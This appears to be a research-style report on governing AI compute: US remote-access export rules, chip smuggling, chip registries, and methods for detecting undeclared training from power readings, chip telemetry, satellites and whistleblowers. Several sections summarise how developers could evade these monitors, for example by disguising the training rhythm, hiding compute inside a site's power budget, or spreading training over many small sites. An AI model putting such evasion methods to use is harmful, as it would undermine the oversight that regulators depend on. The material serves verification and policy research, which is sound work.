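A company that rents out chips can notice a customer's undeclared project. It knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, so it can estimate the largest training run the customer could have done. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, an order too large for any provider to overlook.

It is much harder for the provider to know what the customer is training. Power use and other machine readings give some clues, but the contents of the job are usually private, and many customers have trade secrets to protect. The name on the account may also belong to a reseller or a shell company. If a customer rents from several providers, each sees only part of the customer's activity.

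Proposals for customer checks usually borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to find out who really owns an account. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such a scheme, the US government can't know how Chinese companies use the computing power they rent, or enforce its existing limits.

### The US rule on remote access

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best US chips could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains how this happened. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not expressly say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Demand then rose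 in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

One of those companies is Megaspeed, based in Singapore. According to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

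On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop this kind of renting. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give certain foreign companies access to a "significant volume of computing power". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

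Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the combined computing power of all the chips involved. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

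The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre bought its chips to serve European banks and later starts renting them to a Chinese AI company above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The only general exception is for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

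To comply, a chip supplier has to find out about its customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes, including whether a restricted company directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also required when an unrestricted customer uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company, which makes it harder for restricted companies to avoid the rule by having another company sign the contract.

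At the previous section's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 750 H100s would take slightly more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than a century. The rule could therefore seriously hinder a Chinese laboratory, such as Z.ai, that wants to rent enough chips to train its next flagship model.

The same 750 chips are more than enough for any of the retraining projects or narrow biological models in the previous section's estimates. BIS mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons for the rule, but the required checks cover who owns the customer and include little about what the customer wants to do. A criminal group with a company in an unrestricted country could pass them.

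The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its authority to cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that some rentals of computing power were always illegal, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice has good reason to dispute that.

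### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has both tightened and loosened the limits since then. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP (2026), a US think tank, estimated that this could allow exports of up to one million chips and give Chinese laboratories about four times as many AI chips, adjusted for performance, as China could make that year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by late November. Congress was then preparing to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The act's provisions on remote access could also give BIS's rule a firmer legal basis.

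Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which directly supports the low end of the range. The rest of the range depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

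Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, though countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an October 2026 case against the owner of a Californian computer company. Prosecutors accuse him of telling manufacturers that his servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no licence, and then having freight companies send them on to China. One order, worth about $7.6 million, was for 27 servers with H100 chips. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed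 a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

In another case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers to fool inspectors, according to MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the Justice Department's announcement. One of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another alleged plan, this one to send chips through Thailand.

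To address these routes, the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on who received the chips and how many they received. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips is more than twice the 290,000 that a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need. But the smuggled chips probably belong to many buyers, and they can't all be used to train one model unless somebody brings them together or connects them. Even with the smuggled chips included, China would have had about 2 million H100-equivalents, a small share of the world's total. Export controls have therefore probably limited how many large projects Chinese companies can run, but a determined government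 could still have enough chips for one.

They do even less about small buyers. Someone who wants a few dozen chips to retrain an open-weight model can buy or rent them legally in most of the world.

### Registries and location checks

Customs officers see a chip when it crosses a border, but the smuggling cases involve what happens afterwards. A chip registry would track each chip throughout its life. Under the proposals Rahman describes, owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an advanced chip. Inspectors could then check the chips in a building against the registry.

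Chips could also help to prove where they are. In a method that researchers proposed in 2024, a trusted server sends the chip a fresh mathematical challenge, the chip answers using a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server sending it a message, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would therefore show that the chip wasn't in Beijing, as long as its secret key hadn't left the chip. A slow reply, or none, would give investigators a reason to look for the chip.

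Another proposal would require chips to hold a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, so a stolen or smuggled chip would eventually stop working. This would give the authorities much more power than tracking would, and a foreign buyer might reasonably worry that the US government could use it in a trade dispute.

No such requirement is yet in force in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. In early December 2026 Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

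In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his account from MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

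At the end of November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. The software can track where processors are for US government audits. This is good evidence that tracking works with cooperative customers, but weaker evidence that it would work against an owner who wants to disable it.

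The Act may also be weaker than its supporters hope. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method, such as location signals or "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The alleged use of dummy servers supports this objection.

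The bill covers chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a secret project using chips that never left the United States. Millions of older chips also lack a built-in location check. Their share of total computing power will shrink, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If the world's stock grew at that rate, today's chips would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. But that 16% would still be plenty for someone who wants a narrow model.

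### Small projects and falling costs

The narrow biological models in the previous section's estimates would all fall below the European and Californian thresholds. The repealed US order had a separate limit of 10²³ for biological models, which would have covered the largest of them. No federal rule has replaced it.

Fine-tuning can also stay well below the thresholds. Fine-tuning a model of GLM-5.3's size would take about 52 billion tokens to reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP, more than 170 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models.

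Lowering the thresholds far enough to catch such projects would also cover a great deal of harmless work. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000 in chip rental, which many companies and some university departments can afford, and a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs $1,400. Only a few of the huge number of projects covered would be dangerous, and the amount of compute would not help regulators identify them. For biology, rules about the type of data or the model's abilities make more sense than continuing to lower a general threshold.

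Better algorithms also weaken any fixed threshold. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in the previous section's table, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years. If nobody updates the threshold, new models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover will fall below it, while more and more ordinary commercial models will exceed it. Regulators can adjust the threshold, but they have to know what smaller models can do, and developers who train models in secret won't tell them.

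### Training spread over many sites

Rules for large clusters are based on the assumption that a large training run needs one. Rahman concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by spreading training over many small sites, without registering any of the sites.

The simulation gives reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't prove that anyone could do this with a frontier model today. Its efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can sustain the project for up to two years. A small criminal group would struggle with all of this, so the finding applies mainly to states and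 large companies.

Spreading the work also wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total. Rahman therefore ranks chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures. If a registry covered most of the world's advanced chips, anyone planning such a project would have to divert many of them, and their disappearance could alert the authorities. Rahman recommends basing registration requirements on a cluster's memory as well as its computing speed, because limited memory makes it harder to train a large model well.

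The other measures that Rahman favours rely mostly on people. A project with many sites needs staff, suppliers and money. A whistleblower programme gives the staff and suppliers a safe way to report the project, perhaps for a reward. Financial investigators can follow the purchases, and intelligence agencies can look for the organisation behind them. Inspectors with the right to visit a suspected site at short notice could then check what the machines are doing. The longer the project runs, the more likely one of these measures is to expose it. Intelligence agencies and financial investigators can start now, but a worldwide chip registry and international inspections would need agreements that governments have not yet made.

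## Detecting undeclared training

A company can train a model without declaring it in two ways. It can use a data centre that the authorities know about and claim that the chips are doing something else, or it can use one that nobody has declared. Inspectors can install monitoring equipment at a known site, but they have to find a hidden one by looking for its building, electricity supply, chips or staff.

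The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It draws on 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of their work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that some countries don't trust |
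| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure effects such as power use, and inspectors check part of the declared work | Needs trusted computers for the checks |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
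| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify an agreement on its own, so a country that got past one would still face the others. For now, they expect a determined country could get around the three technical layers, and many of the devices don't exist yet. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and can also expose hidden sites.

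### Why training has a rhythm

To train a large model, a developer divides each batch of data among many chips. The chips first calculate how the model's weights should change, which takes a lot of power. They then exchange results so that they all have the same new weights, and power use falls by about 30% during the exchange. The cycle takes about a second. Engineers call this synchronous training because every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

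Since the chips speed up and slow down together, the data centre's total power use rises and falls with them. A thousand synchronised chips produce a swing a thousand times as large as one chip does, while a thousand chips fluctuating independently produce one only about 32 times as large, because their fluctuations partly cancel out. A data centre that answers users' questions has no such regular swing, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

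*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm that needs only a meter on the site's power supply. Inspectors could own and seal the meter, so they wouldn't have to trust the site owner's chips or software.

The beat wanders, because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. In simulations, a test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of training runs with a steady beat, but only 23% when the beat wandered a lot. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It splits a five-minute recording into 36 short, overlapping frames and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

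Score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − S) ÷ 36

Each L measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen frequency stands out from the typical level in that frame. S is the number of steps the path moves up or down the frequency scale between frames. A training beat drifts slowly, so it keeps a high score. Noise may be strong at one frequency and then at another a few seconds later, but a path that jumps between them loses points. In one example, a recording without a main training run scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

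When the owner did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of the simulated training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every few minutes would be far too slow.

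### When the owner tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of evasion, most of which made little difference. The strongest hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But inspectors would watch for much longer, so the researchers combined all the recordings from a day and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole period. This caught 44% of the hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would not have helped much, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time.

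In small-scale training, the evasion also required 93% more compute to get an equally good model, and a less effective evasion required 267% more. If the 93% held for the $1.4 billion frontier run estimated earlier, it would add about $1.3 billion. The developer would also need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, which would give investigators more chances to discover the training. But an attacker retraining an open-weight model for $800 could easily afford double.

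It is unclear whether evasion would add as much overhead at frontier scale. The measurements come from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on a single chip, while GLM-5.3 has more than 10,000 times as many parameters. Tuning the training settings separately for honest and hidden training reduced the overhead from 93% to 81%.

A more basic weakness of the detection rates is that none of the power recordings came from a real data centre. The simulated training relies on published measurements, but nobody has been able to test it closely against facility-scale data, which is proprietary. The researchers devised the simulation of ordinary use themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. On the one real chip they measured, the rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4%. They would expect this, since a single chip has no others to exchange results with, but the large swing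 the detector relies on still needs testing with many chips and an external meter.

Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment on real hardware in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. The evasions tested reduced the chip's speed by between 28% and 69%. However, the probe took 10 million readings a second right next to the chip, and inspectors are unlikely to get such access.

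Even a perfect detector of this type would only find a regular pattern, which some legitimate computing work also produces. For example, a company that runs a large batch of documents through a model overnight may repeat the same steps thousands of times. The detector also can't distinguish a small training run that the rules allow from a large one that they forbid.

### How much computing a power reading can hide

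To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors need to know how much computing a site has done. Every operation uses energy, so the site's total energy use limits how much it could have done, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this limit is weak. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, and a power meter can't measure any of these. In tests on Nvidia's A100 chip, the operations that used the most energy took about 25 times as much as those that used the least. The same amount of electricity could therefore have powered the declared work alone, or the declared work and a lot of hidden work.

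Hidden work has to satisfy two conditions. The energy it uses must be small enough to pass as part of the declared work, and the chip must have enough spare time to do it. As a fraction of what the chip could do at full capacity on the declared type of work:

Largest hidden fraction = the smaller of U ÷ E and F

U is the energy that inspectors can't rule out as honest use. E is the energy that hidden work equal to the chip's full capacity would need at the lowest possible energy per operation, and F is the spare capacity. The largest hidden fraction was 1.16, in the worst case, when declared work occupied 42% of the chip. The fraction can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than others.

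To test how much work they could hide in practice, the researchers also made pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one with only the declared work and one with extra work. They hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity this way, so the true limit for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden work was a series of simple matrix multiplications, so the test doesn't show that anyone could hide that much useful training.

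Inspectors who know more can lower the limit. If they repeated the declared work on their own computers, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if they also knew the chip's clock speed, which no method is ready to confirm. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. With further assumptions about what sort of work the owner would want to hide and how much power the chip uses on overheads, it falls to 0.059.

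Even at 0.059, the owner of a large site could hide a lot of computation. If that figure applied to 100,000 H100s, the owner could hide the work of 5,900 of them, enough to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven weeks. But it is far from certain that the figure would apply, because the researchers measured individual A100s, using the chips' own energy readings, and do not yet have a way to extend the calculation to a whole data centre.

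### Readings from the chips

Chips already report much more than their power use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips can provide once a second, including temperature, memory use and clock speed. The readings don't include the model's weights or training data, so the check exposes fewer trade secrets than inspecting the software would. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop processor to data-centre chips in groups of up to eight. The runs included training, ordinary use of AI models, and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

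The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that wasn't training. Rahman and Tajdari then devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them, over five rounds. It became very good at catching disguises it had trained on. Against unfamiliar ones from the hardest round, in which the attacker could study the classifier's internal workings, it was right only 43–87% of the time. Training on several chips at once was much easier to catch, and the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it even under an unfamiliar disguise. This is encouraging for detecting large projects, although eight chips are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in a frontier run.

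The results hold only if the readings are genuine. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company can't normally change the readings, because the company controls the underlying software. A cloud company could therefore use a classifier like this one to find out which customers are training models. The classifier is of little use against someone who owns the chips and can send a regulator false readings. To prevent that, chip makers would have to protect the readings from tampering, and the monitoring software would need similar protection.

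### Rare violators and false alarms

Suppose inspectors use a test with a 1% false-alarm rate to monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is secretly training a model. They will wrongly flag about ten of the other 999. If they also flag the site that is secretly training, it will be only one of about eleven flagged sites. At the chip readings' 3.06% false-alarm rate, they would wrongly flag about 31 sites.

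The number of false alarms also depends on how many tests are run. In the power study, the 1% false-alarm rate applied to each five-minute recording, of which there are 288 a day. Inspectors who acted on every alarm would get nearly three false ones a day from each honest site, or about 2,900 a day across all honest sites. The all-day test, at a 0.1% rate, would flag about one honest site but would have a 13% chance of missing a violator who used the strongest evasion.

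As with flagged accounts on a hosted model, an alarm should lead to another check before anyone imposes a penalty. Repeating the same test helps if the first alarm happened by chance, but not if an honest company triggers it every night with the same rhythmic batch job. In that case, inspectors need a different kind of evidence, which they could get by repeating some of the declared work on their own computers or visiting the site. Visiting ten sites is practical if the owners have already agreed to let inspectors in.

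### Finding a building nobody declared

A large AI data centre is hard to hide because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, concludes that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the needs of 10,000 H100s. Cooling towers become economical at about that level of power use. That many chips would fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual.

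The table gives their description of sites of different sizes, along with how much training each could do in 100 days at the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Training in 100 days (FLOP) | What is visible from outside |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Difficult to conceal, even deliberately |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
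| 1,000 | 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.5 × 10²³ | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 chips could pass the European threshold in about a month but would take nearly eight years to complete a frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites are therefore a reasonable way to look for a hidden frontier project, but they are close to useless for finding someone retraining an open-weight model, because the 64 chips in the earlier estimate would fit easily in the container.

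The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single experiment, in which a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide a data centre with 10,000 chips or even, with difficulty, 100,000. Aircraft and drones can take closer pictures, but flying them over a country requires either permission or secrecy.

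Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day and most commercial buildings don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Investigators would also have to rule out cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, paper mills and other places that run around the clock. The records help less with a 0.1-megawatt site, because millions of ordinary businesses each use at least that much power.

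Some sites may not appear in grid records. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state might therefore be able to power a large site secretly. Signs of underground construction could reveal such a site, but they may not show whether it is a data centre.

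### Following the chips

Investigators can also look for chips that are unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It had also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, but investigators can ask the owner.

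That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be more than enough for a frontier training run, but someone would have to bring them together, as with the smuggled chips.

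Koopmanschap and Barten build on MIRI's proposed agreement, which would bring AI chips together in monitored facilities. They argue that falling training costs weaken chip tracking less than they weaken searches for buildings. If a dangerous model needs a tenth as many chips in a year's time, inspectors searching for buildings will have to find much smaller sites among many more ordinary ones, while inspectors who track every new chip from the factory can continue as before.

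Tracking chips is practical because few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors could not track a factory's chips, governments could in principle stop its production.

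This is a good argument for tracking new chips, but inspectors would still have to find the ones companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't analyze consumer graphics cards or legal and political obstacles. Those obstacles may be larger than the technical ones, because every country with an important factory would have to let inspectors in.

### People who know about the site

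Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends partly on how many people know about the undeclared training.

A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. Suppose that each person has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in any year, whatever the others do. The time until there is a 50% chance that someone has reported it is about:

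Years = ln 2 ÷ (number of people × 0.005)

This is a little over three months for 500 people and about seven years for 20. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and a government could choose loyal staff and threaten anyone who talks. Still, staff are much more likely to expose a frontier project than a quick retraining job.

Interviews can help when investigators already suspect something, because people hiding a project have to keep their stories consistent. Better lie detection might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

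Intelligence agencies can watch another country's AI developers, data centres and chip makers without its cooperation. But they often have to protect their sources, so other governments must decide whether to believe an accusation they can't check.

An inspection could settle whether a site is being used for undeclared training. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include "challenge inspections", in which inspectors can demand to visit a suspected site. If a country refuses, Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could presume it is breaking the rules, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But an honest country might also refuse, for fear that the inspectors would steal its models or military secrets. The presumption would be fair only if inspectors could check what the chips are doing without learning those secrets.

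## Comparing the risk of the two routes

Open deployment gives many people a small chance of doing harm, while covert training gives a few powerful organisations a better chance of doing far more harm. One way to compare the two is to estimate the expected harm from each. Nobody has good figures for most of the inputs, but the estimate still shows which inputs could reverse the comparison.

### Expected harm

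For one type of actor, such as lone criminals or states:

Expected harm = number attempting × chance of obtaining the capability × chance of success × size of the harm

The total risk from a route is the sum over every type of actor who might use it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a shorter formula for terrorism, attempt rate × success rate × severity, which it describes as a standard model. Separating access from success is useful here because the two routes differ so much in how hard the capability is to get.

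The numbers in this example are invented. In one year, a thousand small actors try to misuse a deployed model, and each of five states has a 2% chance of trying to train a model in secret for a harmful purpose.

| | Small actors, deployed model | States, covert training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of actors | 1,000 | 5 |
| Share attempting | 100% | 2% |
| Chance of obtaining the capability | 90% | 50% |
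| Chance of success | 0.1% | 20% |
| Harm from each success | 1 | 100 |
| **Expected harm** | **0.9** | **1.0** |

The totals are almost equal, so small changes can reverse the ranking. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Deployed model | Covert training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every small actor gets access | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards halve small actors' access, to 45% | 0.45 | 1.0 |
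| Small actors succeed 1% of the time | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Each state has a 1% chance of trying | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| States can always train in secret | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| A state's attack does ten times as much harm | 0.9 | 10.0 |

Doubling any input doubles the total, so the inputs that matter most are those that could plausibly change the most. Small actors already get access 90% of the time, so removing every remaining obstacle would raise their total only to 1.0. But their success rate is only one in a thousand, so a more capable model could raise it tenfold. States' chance of training in secret can at most double, but an estimate of the damage they would do could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

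The inputs also affect one another. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI help with planning to increase both the number of terrorist attacks people attempt and the share that succeed. If a better model doubled both, expected harm would quadruple.

Two routes with similar totals can differ greatly in how often they lead to a successful attack. In the example, there is about a 59% chance that at least one small actor succeeds in a given year, but only a 1% chance that a state does. A government would soon have plenty of evidence about the first risk, but it would have a 37% chance of going a century without seeing an example of the second. The lack of a known attack with a secretly trained model is therefore weak evidence about which route is more dangerous.

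### An estimate for one kind of attack

In GovAI's report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti applies a more detailed version of this formula to a single threat, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would get past other obstacles such as the police, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

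Righetti estimates that without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus, and that each year there is a 0.15% chance of an epidemic caused by an attack with an engineered virus. He then considers a future AI system that enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1%. The chance rises less than the number of people partly because most of the newly capable people have less training in biology, and Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try.

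Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people identify new viruses capable of causing an epidemic, the figure could reach 50,000. These are averages over unlikely events, so most years would have no deaths. The trial of novices described earlier did not find a gain of 10 percentage points with models from mid-2025.

Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the work and gave a middle estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range. A range this wide can support a decision about safeguards, because even its low end means many deaths, but it is much less useful for ranking the two routes. In the invented example, increasing one input by about 11% was enough to cancel the difference between the routes, while the top of Righetti's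 range is about 250 times the bottom.

Righetti deliberately leaves out state programmes, which need separate analysis. No comparable estimate of covert training exists to set beside his figures.

### What the model adds

The formula counts all the harm these actors do, including harm they would have done anyway. Suppose 0.08% of the small actors in the example would have succeeded with a search engine and other existing tools. The deployed model then adds only 0.02 percentage points to their success rate, and the harm attributable to it falls from 0.9 to 0.18.

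*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this difference, called the marginal risk, central to the debate about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises that paper's method. An analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk and defences that exist without open-weight models, and gives evidence of how much risk a release would add. The analyst then considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainty.

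Kapoor and colleagues looked at seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that the risk was low. They did judge it low in some cases, such as automated searches for software flaws, where people had experience with earlier technology.

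That judgement suited the open-weight models of early 2024, such as Llama 2, but it is out of date for GLM-5.3, which built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Comparing a new model with existing tools is still a sound method, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still failed to do this systematically. They recommend the most thorough testing, outside audits and continued monitoring for any open-weight release that is more capable than the best closed models, because attackers could not get the same ability elsewhere.

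A baseline also helps avoid blaming AI for changes with other causes. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They attribute the spread so far to human skill rather than AI. If a capable open-weight model had come out in 2021, someone looking only at the number of attacks might have blamed it for the increase.

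Analysts should judge covert training the same way. A state that trains its own model gains only what that model can do beyond the models it could already download, rent or steal. If the states in the example could succeed 15% of the time with an open-weight model and 20% with their own, covert training would add 0.25 to expected harm instead of 1.0.

### Why waiting usually beats training

An organisation that wants the hacking skills of a newly released closed model could train a similar model in secret or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to do so.

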